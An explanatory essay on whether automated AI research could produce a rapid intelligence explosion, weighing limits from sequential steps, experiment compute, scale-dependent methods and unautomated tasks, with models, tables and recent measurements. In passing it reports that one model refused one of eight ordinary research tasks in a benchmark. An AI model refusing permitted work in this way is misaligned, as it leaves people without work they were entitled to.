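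The claim comes from a model of one person directing AI agents. A task consists of E decisions, and a fixed share of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the output, correct mistakes and break the task into pieces. Each kind of effort grows in proportion to E, so a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to E.

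Liang lists five assumptions:

- The decisions are roughly independent of each other.
- Each decision is either novel or routine.
- Checking takes effort in proportion to the amount of output.
- The person already knows what they want.
- The agent doesn't learn during the task.

These assumptions support a conclusion about how much work there is, but not about whether it must be done one step after another. A thousand independent decisions are a lot of work for one person, but a thousand people could take one each. When Liang extends the model to teams, the calendar time for a task grows only with the square root of its size, so a task four times as large takes twice as long. If anything, the first assumption makes the work easier to divide.

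Liang's argument about insight is that each breakthrough depends on understanding the results of the one before. That is often true, but extra copies of a model can still shorten the wait for each breakthrough. Suppose one researcher has the same small chance of finding the next insight every day and takes 100 days on average. Ten researchers searching independently would find it in about ten days on average, and then they could all start on the next. Ten copies of one model would take longer than ten such researchers, because copies tend to have the same ideas. The extra copies would still help unless they all thought exactly alike, or the insight took a fixed amount of thought that couldn't be divided among them.

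Liang also cites an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if working in parallel helped, AI companies would already have moved thousands of researchers onto their hardest problems. But crowding would also discourage this, and the companies need their researchers for other work.

The model might not describe future AI systems. Liang thinks the framework is most likely to fail because of agents that learn during a task, since the share of their decisions that are novel would fall as they worked. Work that a machine can check is another exception. Liang also accepts that an AI system thinking 100 times as fast as a person could do a year's worth of sequential thinking in a few days. AI research could therefore still speed up a great deal even if the claim about copies were right.

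### More copies and faster thinking

Running more copies of an AI and running each copy faster both add to the number of effective researchers. The estimate of 20 million AI researchers depends on how many tokens they produce in total, not on how fast each one thinks. A million copies working at human speed produce as many tokens as 10,000 copies working 100 times as fast, but the 10,000 faster copies would finish a long chain of reasoning much sooner. To some extent, a company can choose to run fewer copies faster.

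Consider a project that takes 100 days, of which 30 are computation and 70 are thought. The researchers think, run an experiment, think about the result and run another, so the two never overlap. If none of the thinking can be divided, a thousand extra copies leave the project at 100 days. If half of it divides perfectly, they bring the total down to about 65 days, for a speed-up of 1.5x. Faster thinking helps with all of it:

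| Change | Days of computation | Days of thought | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 100 | 1x |
| Thought 10 times as fast | 30 | 7 | 37 | 2.7x |
| Thought 100 times as fast | 30 | 0.7 | 30.7 | 3.3x |
| Thought 100 times as fast, computation halved | 15 | 0.7 | 15.7 | 6.4x |
| Thought 100 times as fast, computation cut to a tenth | 3 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 27x |

Speeding up thinking from 10 to 100 times as fast saves only about six days, because computation already takes up most of the project. Even with instant thought, the project would still take 30 days, a speed-up of 3.3x. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits the speed-up of the whole. After the first large gain in thinking speed, a company would benefit more from shortening its experiments than from making its researchers even faster.

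### Shortening the chain

Faster thinking can also shorten the computation. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments were the main limit, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human labour on designing the most useful ones and analysing the data in great detail. In the example, researchers who learned twice as much from each experiment might need half as many rounds. It is hard to say how much this would help, since some results are surprising no matter how long researchers think beforehand.

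Companies can also shorten training runs. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, calculates how much this would slow acceleration. It starts from an estimate that, after full automation, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company also has to halve its training time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. Doubling the pace then takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

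The delay is much greater if automation arrives before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought also modelled a case in which software progress is already about ten times as fast as today but training still takes 100 days. In one version, the pace of progress doubles with every three doublings of efficiency. AI ability then goes to infinity after 5 months if new models need no training time, 10 months if the initial run takes 30 days, and 16 months if it takes 100 days. Real progress would hit some other limit first, but the comparison suggests that retraining could make a fast explosion take two or three times as long.

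All of this assumes that a training run needing half as much compute also takes half as long. Forethought says retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if the chain of sequential adjustments in training can't get shorter.

A company can also avoid some retraining by improving the same model repeatedly. Better prompts and tools take effect immediately, as do methods that make a model cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues mention this as a possible way around long training runs, but say it is unclear how far it can go. In the quickest version, an agent keeps redesigning the software around it, and each round might take seconds. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects the gains from this to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

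Better tools could allow more work to be done in parallel, as the simulator does for the robot factory. The equivalent in AI research might be a reliable way to predict the results of a large experiment from many tiny ones. But inventing and testing such a method would also involve steps that must be done one after another.

### How short the steps can get

Ord defines the feedback loop's "generation time" as the time between one improvement in AI and the next improvement it helps to produce. Improving an agent's surrounding software can take seconds, improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

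If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, AI ability can't go to infinity in a finite time, although it does in Forethought's model and others like it. Only a limited number of generations fit into a year, and each adds a limited amount, even if the gain per generation keeps increasing.

Progress could still become extremely fast. If each round doubled AI ability and the length of a round fell from a year to a month, ability would go from doubling each year to growing by a factor of 4,096. Ord thinks it quite plausible that each round would bring a roughly constant percentage gain. In that case, progress would accelerate while the rounds were getting shorter, continue at a high but steady rate once they reached their minimum length, and eventually level off as AI approached some limit on its ability. The steady phase resembles Trammell's third case, although here the cause is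 the minimum length of a round rather than a limit on how many researchers can work at once.

Ord therefore suggests requiring frontier AI companies to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and the later training in which models learn from problems with checkable answers.

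## Experiments need computers as well as researchers

Even when experiments are short and can run side by side, they need chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 620,000 H100s for training and experiments in October 2025. If 5,000 human researchers shared them equally, each would have about 120 chips. A million AI researchers would have 0.6 of a chip each, and 20 million would each get one chip for about 45 minutes a day. At that rate, a small project that needs 40 hours on one H100 would take almost eight weeks.

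In practice, a company would use its chips for the most promising experiments rather than divide them like this. Most of its AI researchers would do other work, such as criticising each other's designs, speeding up code or studying old results. The size of the speed-up therefore depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments.

### The limit with a fixed number of chips

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function:

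Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is the number of effective researchers, all measured as multiples of today's level. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters today. The formula takes a kind of average of K and L, which is an ordinary weighted average when ρ (rho) is 1 and moves closer to the smaller input as ρ becomes more negative. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1−ρ), so a negative ρ means σ is below 1.

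If the number of chips stays fixed, K is 1 and the formula becomes:

Y = [a + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as the workforce grows. At ρ = −0.2, it is 0.25 for a thousand times as many researchers and 0.06 for a million times as many. As the number of researchers grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and Y approaches a^(1/ρ). If both inputs have equal weight, this limit is (1/2)^(−5) = 2^5 = 32, so progress can't go more than 32 times as fast, however many researchers the company adds and however clever they are.

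The limit is very sensitive to ρ. The table uses equal weights and ignores crowding among researchers:

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times as many researchers | Limit with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 32× | none |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the limit between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI had used an estimate of σ = 0.7 for US manufacturing (ρ of about −0.4) to argue that a software-driven explosion would stop early.

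The speedup also depends on a, the weight on compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute and a third on researchers. In a competitive market, those shares should match the weights. Raising a from one-half to two-thirds cuts the limit at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6, and the gain from a thousandfold workforce from 10 to about 4. With a at two-thirds, a thousandfold workforce would make progress only ten times as fast even at ρ = 0, where there is no limit. The weight could also affect whether progress keeps accelerating after full automation.

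### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. If companies keep their costs as low as possible, the amount of research compute they use per employee should follow a simple rule:

compute per employee = constant × (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

Chips have become much cheaper relative to wages. The more compute per employee companies bought in response, the higher σ is. Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

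Their first estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, halving the price of compute would lead a company to use about six times as much of it per employee. Researchers and compute could easily replace each other, so a fixed stock of chips would set no upper limit on the pace of AI progress.

The second estimate replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. If experiments have to grow with those models, each one has become more expensive over time, even though chips have become cheaper. The cost of an experiment has risen faster than wages, yet companies have put a larger share of their money into compute, as they would if researchers couldn't make up for missing experiments. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra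 researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which is central to the second version. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ if it were the same every year, but it could if it changed over time.

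*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an uncertain estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while the other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

One reason to prefer the second version is that adding the size of training runs to the calculation reversed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. The main dispute is therefore whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that settling the question will take more data.

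### Why AI research may differ from a factory

Forethought estimates that ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, higher than most estimates for other industries. One argument is that those estimates come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment varied by a factor of about two, while AI might raise it a thousandfold. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.

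These are good reasons to distrust the factory figures, but they don't show that the true value is higher. The formula could also fail in the other direction at a thousandfold increase.

We also can't learn much from factory data about the effect of having better workers, as opposed to more workers. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times as fast. That is above the limit of 5.7 for ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, even though the best human researchers are presumably far from the best possible ones. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but people who expect a limit near 6 have to explain why these researchers are wrong.

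Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This is right as long as experiments can keep using models of that ability. If each experiment has to use, say, 1% of the compute of the largest training run, greater efficiency doesn't increase the number of experiments, because the company uses the gain to train a better model with the same compute. The company could run more experiments by temporarily training a model of unchanged ability with less compute, but this would delay building a better one.

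Researchers might not need such large experiments. Forethought argues that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the number of experiments near that size must have fallen, yet algorithms kept improving. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) replies that "small" experiments have themselves grown. An experiment on a few hundred H100s is small next to the training of GPT-4, but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier. The research workforce was also growing, which may have made up for having fewer large experiments. So the history suggests that experiments can grow more slowly than the largest models, but not that they can stay the same size while those models grow.

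Spending patterns are harder to reconcile with a low σ. If compute and researchers were poor substitutes, companies should spend a smaller share of their money on compute as it gets cheaper, and there is little sign that they do. The formula also gives strange results for the past. The compute behind leading language models grew about ten-millionfold in roughly a decade. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, the formula implies that today's researchers would progress at less than a millionth of their present pace with a ten-millionth of today's compute. New ideas were easier to find a decade ago, but probably not by enough to offset so large a slowdown.

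However, both objections apply to a limit on raw compute. They are much weaker if the scarce input is large experiments, because those have become more expensive and their number hasn't grown ten-millionfold.

Forethought tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) at least 100,000-fold in under a year. It also thinks the shortage of compute would matter little in the early stages if ρ is between −0.2 and 0. That seems to understate the effect of the shortage when the workforce grows a thousandfold, since the table gives a speed-up of only 10-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 32-fold at ρ = 0.

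### Methods that need large models

Small experiments are a good substitute for large ones only if they show which methods will work at scale. Some methods are scale-dependent, meaning their advantage grows with training compute. If a method halves the compute needed for a small model but cuts it a hundredfold for a large one, a researcher who trains only small models will see just the halving.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated how much past progress was of this kind. By an earlier estimate, algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took small models, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all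 the changes they tested, including the switch to a new kind of network, gave a 7.9x gain, far less than the 21.7x expected from multiplying the separate gains.

They then trained LSTMs, an older type of network, and Transformers, which came out in 2017 and underlie today's language models, at a range of sizes. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They extrapolated that it would be about 77 times as efficient at the amount of compute leading models used in 2017.

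The reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360x by 2023 for models near the frontier. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and a better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. At a small fixed amount of compute, total progress over about a decade might have been only 20x.

These numbers depend heavily on extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test improvements in training data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most software progress came from better data.

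In another respect they may have understated how much depends on scale. They counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a fixed 2x gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies that found gains of 7x and 20x, both growing with compute.

In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman suggests that if breakthroughs like the Transformer and mixture-of-experts help only at large scale, a million automated researchers with a fraction of a chip each could easily miss the next one.

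Small experiments have misled researchers before. In 2020, a widely used recipe recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, with comparatively little extra data. A 2022 study corrected the recipe, which was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was no problem, so its value became clear only as models grew. Small experiments can also make a method look better than it is at larger scale. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce but does harm when there is enough of it.

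But a scale-dependent method can still show a benefit at small scale. The Transformer was already far ahead in Gundlach and colleagues' small models, and its lead widened from one size to the next. Researchers can look for such trends by testing an idea at several sizes, and automated researchers could do this for thousands of ideas. It is harder to spot methods that show no benefit, or do worse, until the model is large. Nobody knows how many important methods are like that.

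Even with scale dependence, progress could continue if the supply of chips froze. A company would still have its present chips, and today's largest models may benefit from methods that nobody has found because nobody could test them at this size before. Forethought therefore thinks scale dependence could count for or against an explosion. The past rate of progress would be a poor guide either way, because compute was growing rapidly at the time.

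### Choosing better experiments

AI researchers could also get more out of each chip by choosing their experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this with eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI system under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI agent wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100.

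Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it got roughly as far in 17 hours of computation as the best expert did in 40. It refused one task, so its score comes from the other seven.

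In the production function, the limit on the pace rises in proportion to K. If a company's researchers got 2.3 times as much out of every experiment, a limit of 32 would become 74, and one of 7.6 would become about 17. This assumes L doesn't already include the benefit of better judgement. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and another year at that rate would raise the limit a further sixteenfold.

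One reason to expect less is that the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of accelerating. Another is that when progress on a task levels off, a slightly better result can save many hours of computation, so efficiency can rise much faster than the quality of the work.

The tasks also suited automation because each had a fast and reliable score, which real research problems often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, the model's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see the method. With so few tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. The tasks also didn't involve choosing a problem or finding out whether a method works on very large models.

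Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most used known methods or combined them, and none contained a component new to the literature. The final submissions from the study's experts didn't either, but the experts were better at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment.

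Another test came closer to measuring how well thinking can replace compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began to predict results and set conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency rose by 38%, though the uncertainty range included no gain, and total costs rose by 53%.

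In these tests, an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the coding agent and the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert. A company could pay for far more AI thinking per experiment than Jaffe and Sherburn tried, but nobody has measured how much that would help.

### How fast the supply of chips is growing

Outside the thought experiment, the number of chips is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If a company's experiment compute grew at that rate, a limit of 32 times today's pace would rise to about 106 times after a year.

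Growth like this helps less if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year in the training compute of notable models. If both rates continued, the world's chips could support about a fifth fewer frontier-sized experiments each year.

Companies can't get much more compute for experiments by reallocating what they have, either. If 90% of research and development compute already goes to experiments, cancelling every final training run would increase the compute for experiments by only 11%. A company could also use the chips that serve its customers, but its AI researchers would need many of those to run on.

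The stock of chips would grow more slowly than the number of AI researchers. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, it increases by about 80% in six months, while the number of AI researchers could grow a thousandfold as soon as a capable enough model is ready. During those six months, the company would have to make progress mostly with the chips it already had.

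## Research tasks that AI does not yet do well

The calculations so far mostly treat an AI researcher as a full replacement for a human one. Today's systems do some research tasks very well and others badly, so people still do part of the work at human speed.

If a researcher spends half her week writing code, even an AI system that wrote it all instantly couldn't make her more than twice as fast. Amdahl's law, which also limits the gain from faster thinking, has a general formula:

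speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The rest of the work, 1 − f, takes as long as before.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up (f) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.9 | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 0.99 | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

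The last few tasks that people still do matter far more than their share of the work suggests. When AI already does half the work quickly, making it another ten times faster barely speeds up the research overall. Extending AI from 90% of the work to 99% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times, because the time that people still need falls from a tenth of the original to a hundredth.

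### When people move to the remaining tasks

A company can gain more from automation than a researcher with a fixed list of steps, because it can move its programmers to the tasks that AI can't do. It can also use more of the work that AI does well to make up for what is still scarce. For example, it can analyse each experiment in twenty ways when nobody has time to think hard about which analysis is best.

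Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models such a company. It has L human researchers, and AI can do a share α of the research tasks, weighted by how much labour each task needs. The elasticity of substitution σ here applies to tasks instead of to researchers and chips, and Tadepalli assumes that it is below 1. However much AI labour the company has, its research capacity, measured in human researchers, can't exceed:

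L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ is close to 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions. With 90% of tasks automated, capacity is then at most 10 times L, as in Amdahl's law, because the people who used to cover all the tasks can give each remaining task ten times as much labour.

If σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times L. A factor of 10 still comes from moving people, and the other from abundant AI work partly making up for scarce human work. Nobody knows the right value of σ. Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, so at 90% automation the limit could be anywhere from 10 to about 760,000 times L. A limit near the top of that range would hardly matter, because the company would run out of AI labour or chips first.

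To get near the limit, a company also needs enough AI labour. Let X be the amount it has, counted in equivalents of one human researcher. When σ is 0.5, Tadepalli's formula for research capacity becomes:

capacity = 1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²/L)

The table gives capacity as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone:

| Share of tasks automated | AI labour 10 times human labour | AI labour 1,000 times human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
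|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6× | 4.0× | 4× |
| 90% | 11× | 93× | 100× |
| 99% | 11× | 926× | 10,000× |

With half of the tasks automated, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises capacity by only a tenth. But if there is ten times as much AI labour as human labour, raising automation from 90% to 99% of tasks brings no benefit. The company would have so little AI labour for each task that people would return to some of the automated ones. The formula would then no longer apply, and capacity would simply be the sum of the two workforces.

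A company with a fixed number of chips therefore needs AI to become both more capable, so that it can take over further tasks, and more efficient, so that the same chips provide more labour for the tasks it has already taken over. If an AI system could do everything a researcher does but needed a whole data centre to run, that data centre would add the labour of only one researcher.

These figures are for research labour. Progress would speed up by less, because adding researchers has diminishing returns and because experiments also need compute, which Tadepalli's model leaves out.

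### Jones's three determinants

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget rather than a fixed staff. The laboratory can spend its money on people or machines, and it uses a machine for a task only when the machine produces more per dollar than a person would. Jones asks how much faster the same budget would produce results if machines took over some tasks in this way, in any field from cancer drugs to software.

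In Jones's model, the answer depends on three things:

- the share of research tasks that AI can perform;
- how productive AI is at those tasks;
- how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the rest.

If C is how many times more a dollar buys when the laboratory spends it on AI, and α and σ have the same meaning as before, the gain over a laboratory that uses only people is:

speed-up = [αC^(σ−1) + (1 − α)]^(−1/(1−σ))

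If half of the tasks are automated and σ is 0.5, AI that is 100 times as cost-effective as people makes research 3.3 times as fast. As AI's relative cost-effectiveness grows without limit, the speed-up approaches a factor of 4, the same limit as in Tadepalli's model.

Jones also derives a rule for small improvements. If AI becomes 1% more productive at the tasks it already does, research speeds up by 1% multiplied by the share of the budget spent on machines. That share falls as AI gets better. In the same example, machines take half of the budget when they are only just worth using, but 9% once they are 100 times as cost-effective, with the rest going to people doing what machines can't. A further 1% improvement would then speed up research by only 0.09%.

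Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". In Jones's model, these returns can be very small, even for extraordinarily capable AI, unless its abilities spread to new tasks.

The model also shows how misleading an average score can be. Suppose AI is 10,000 times as productive as a person at half of the tasks it does, and only as productive as a person at the other half. With σ at 0.5, it speeds up research only as much as a system that is about 4 times as productive at all of them, even though its average is about 5,000 times. To estimate a speed-up, we need to know how well AI does at its weakest tasks, which most benchmarks aren't designed to measure.

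### Success rates at OpenAI

In a November 2026 report, OpenAI estimated how often coding agents completed assigned research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

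The differences between types of task were larger. From the start of August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. The work left for people therefore includes some coding as well as judgement.

These rates describe tasks that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI cautioned that people may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. Researchers may have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, which would raise the success rate, but they may also have begun to delegate harder tasks, which would lower it.

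A success rate is also different from the share f in Amdahl's law, because failures cost time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and she does the whole task herself whenever the agent fails:

| Agent's success rate | Her average time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 hours 35 minutes | 1.2× |
| 46% | 1 hour 57 minutes | 1.5× |
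| 79% | 58 minutes | 3.1× |

If she split her time equally between tasks with the highest and lowest of these rates, she would work about 1.7 times as fast overall. The true gain could be larger, because a failed attempt may still leave her with a useful draft, or smaller if she overlooks an error.

Long projects are harder still. An agent with a 46% chance of finishing each task will finish five in a row without help only 2% of the time, if the chances are independent. At 79%, it would do so less than a third of the time. People therefore have to stay involved in most projects, although agents may do most of the work.

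The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, in interviews with OpenAI, the company's researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless AI output. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's main models. But they said that for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

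### What eight times as much code implies

In September 2026 John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, discussed these weak points with Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Even if a model can write far more code than a person, Schulman said, "it doesn't make you 100X more productive". The model holds the researcher back where its judgement is worse or where it can't check its own work well enough.

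Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its average contributor merged 8 times as much code per day into the company's shared code as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from this figure how much more research each person was producing.

The simplest version of the calculation treats research as a product of two inputs:

research output = code^a × other work^(1−a)

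Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time coding, which makes the exponent a equal to 0.5, and that AI helps only with coding. Eight times as much code then gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much research.

That formula fixes the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work at 1. Kwa also tried other values, on the assumption that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. These are the results for three values:

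| σ between coding and other work | Increase in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

Surprisingly, the answer hardly changes with σ, even though σ mattered a lot earlier. This is because Kwa starts from the amount of code people produced, not from how fast AI can write it. If extra code were of little use without other work, researchers would spend less time coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI made them extremely fast at it. That would also free a lot of time for the other work. If extra code were very useful, they would spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller gain in speed would be enough.

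Kwa also uses the figure to argue against very low values of σ. If research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, instant coding would let researchers at most double their other work. They could then use at most twice as much code, not eight times as much.

Critics could object that if people produced eight times as much code when research could use only twice as much, most of it may not have been worth writing. Kwa rules this out by assuming that people spend their time well, but they might write extra code because it has become fun or because colleagues notice it.

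In a METR experiment in early 2025, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff have much more practice with much better tools, so they are less likely to make the same error, but the experiment shows why their time allocation is weak evidence of what helps.

A line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. In the same experiment, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same things, which is Kwa's rough central estimate, the real increase in code would be 4.4-fold, and research output would have risen about 2.1-fold.

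Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the growth. Output per contributor rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, to 5.8 times one quarter later. The newer models don't seem much more verbose than the older ones.

Nate Rush, one of the people at METR who disagree with Kwa, thinks a single measure can't support such a firm conclusion. If the code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it has very little value, the real increase is about 2.7-fold, and Kwa's formula then gives a 1.6-fold increase in research. Rush also notes that Anthropic counts everyone who contributes code, so some of the growth could come from people who build products and do no research.

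Kwa still puts the most likely gain at around 2.5-fold and considers a gain below twofold possible but unlikely. The estimate could also be too low, since it excludes any help AI gives with reading, planning or analysis. It covers only a researcher's output, while Anthropic's overall pace also depends on chips, so it doesn't contradict the company's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling that pace.

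The disagreement is mostly about the value of the extra code, and counting more lines won't settle it. A May survey by METR (2026) asked people separately how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work, as judged by them, their team or their leadership. Someone who builds a dashboard in ten minutes instead of five hours has worked 30 times as fast, but may have added very little value if she would never have built it by hand.

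Experiments could measure the difference more reliably, but they have become harder to run. In METR's later study, developers did each task with or without AI, as METR instructed. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most.

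### How quickly AI is taking over the remaining tasks

People who expect a large speed-up can accept Amdahl's law and reply that f is rising fast. A speed-up limit of 2 matters little if it will be 10 next year and 100 the year after.

The most direct evidence for this comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic sorted its work into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

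"Led" means Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found and fixed the fault in a broken pipeline, tested the fix, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The ratings come partly from Claude, which could bias them.

If AI did that 26% with no human help and none of the rest, Tadepalli's limit would be 1.4 times L with σ close to 0 and 1.8 times L with σ at 0.5. AI also helps with much of the remaining 74%, so the actual gain could be greater. But the limit is low enough that the next few increases in the share would matter much more than the whole rise since February.

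Tadepalli uses the lengths of the tasks that AI can do to estimate how fast the human-only share is shrinking. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper that Kwa also worked on, defined a model's time horizon as how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon of the leading models doubled every 131 days between 2023 and 2025. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's test that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

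At that rate, AI would take over about 92% of the remaining human-only work in a year. With σ close to 0, this would raise the human-labour limit more than twelvefold. The 60% is uncertain, though, and Tadepalli's range for the distribution of task lengths gives a yearly figure between 63% and 97%. More than half of the growth in time horizons came from more computing power, so that growth would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing.

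A bigger problem is that in Tadepalli's model, AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. But the success rates of OpenAI's agents range from 25% to 79% depending on the type of work. If choosing a research direction is hard for AI for reasons other than the time it takes, a longer time horizon may not help much.

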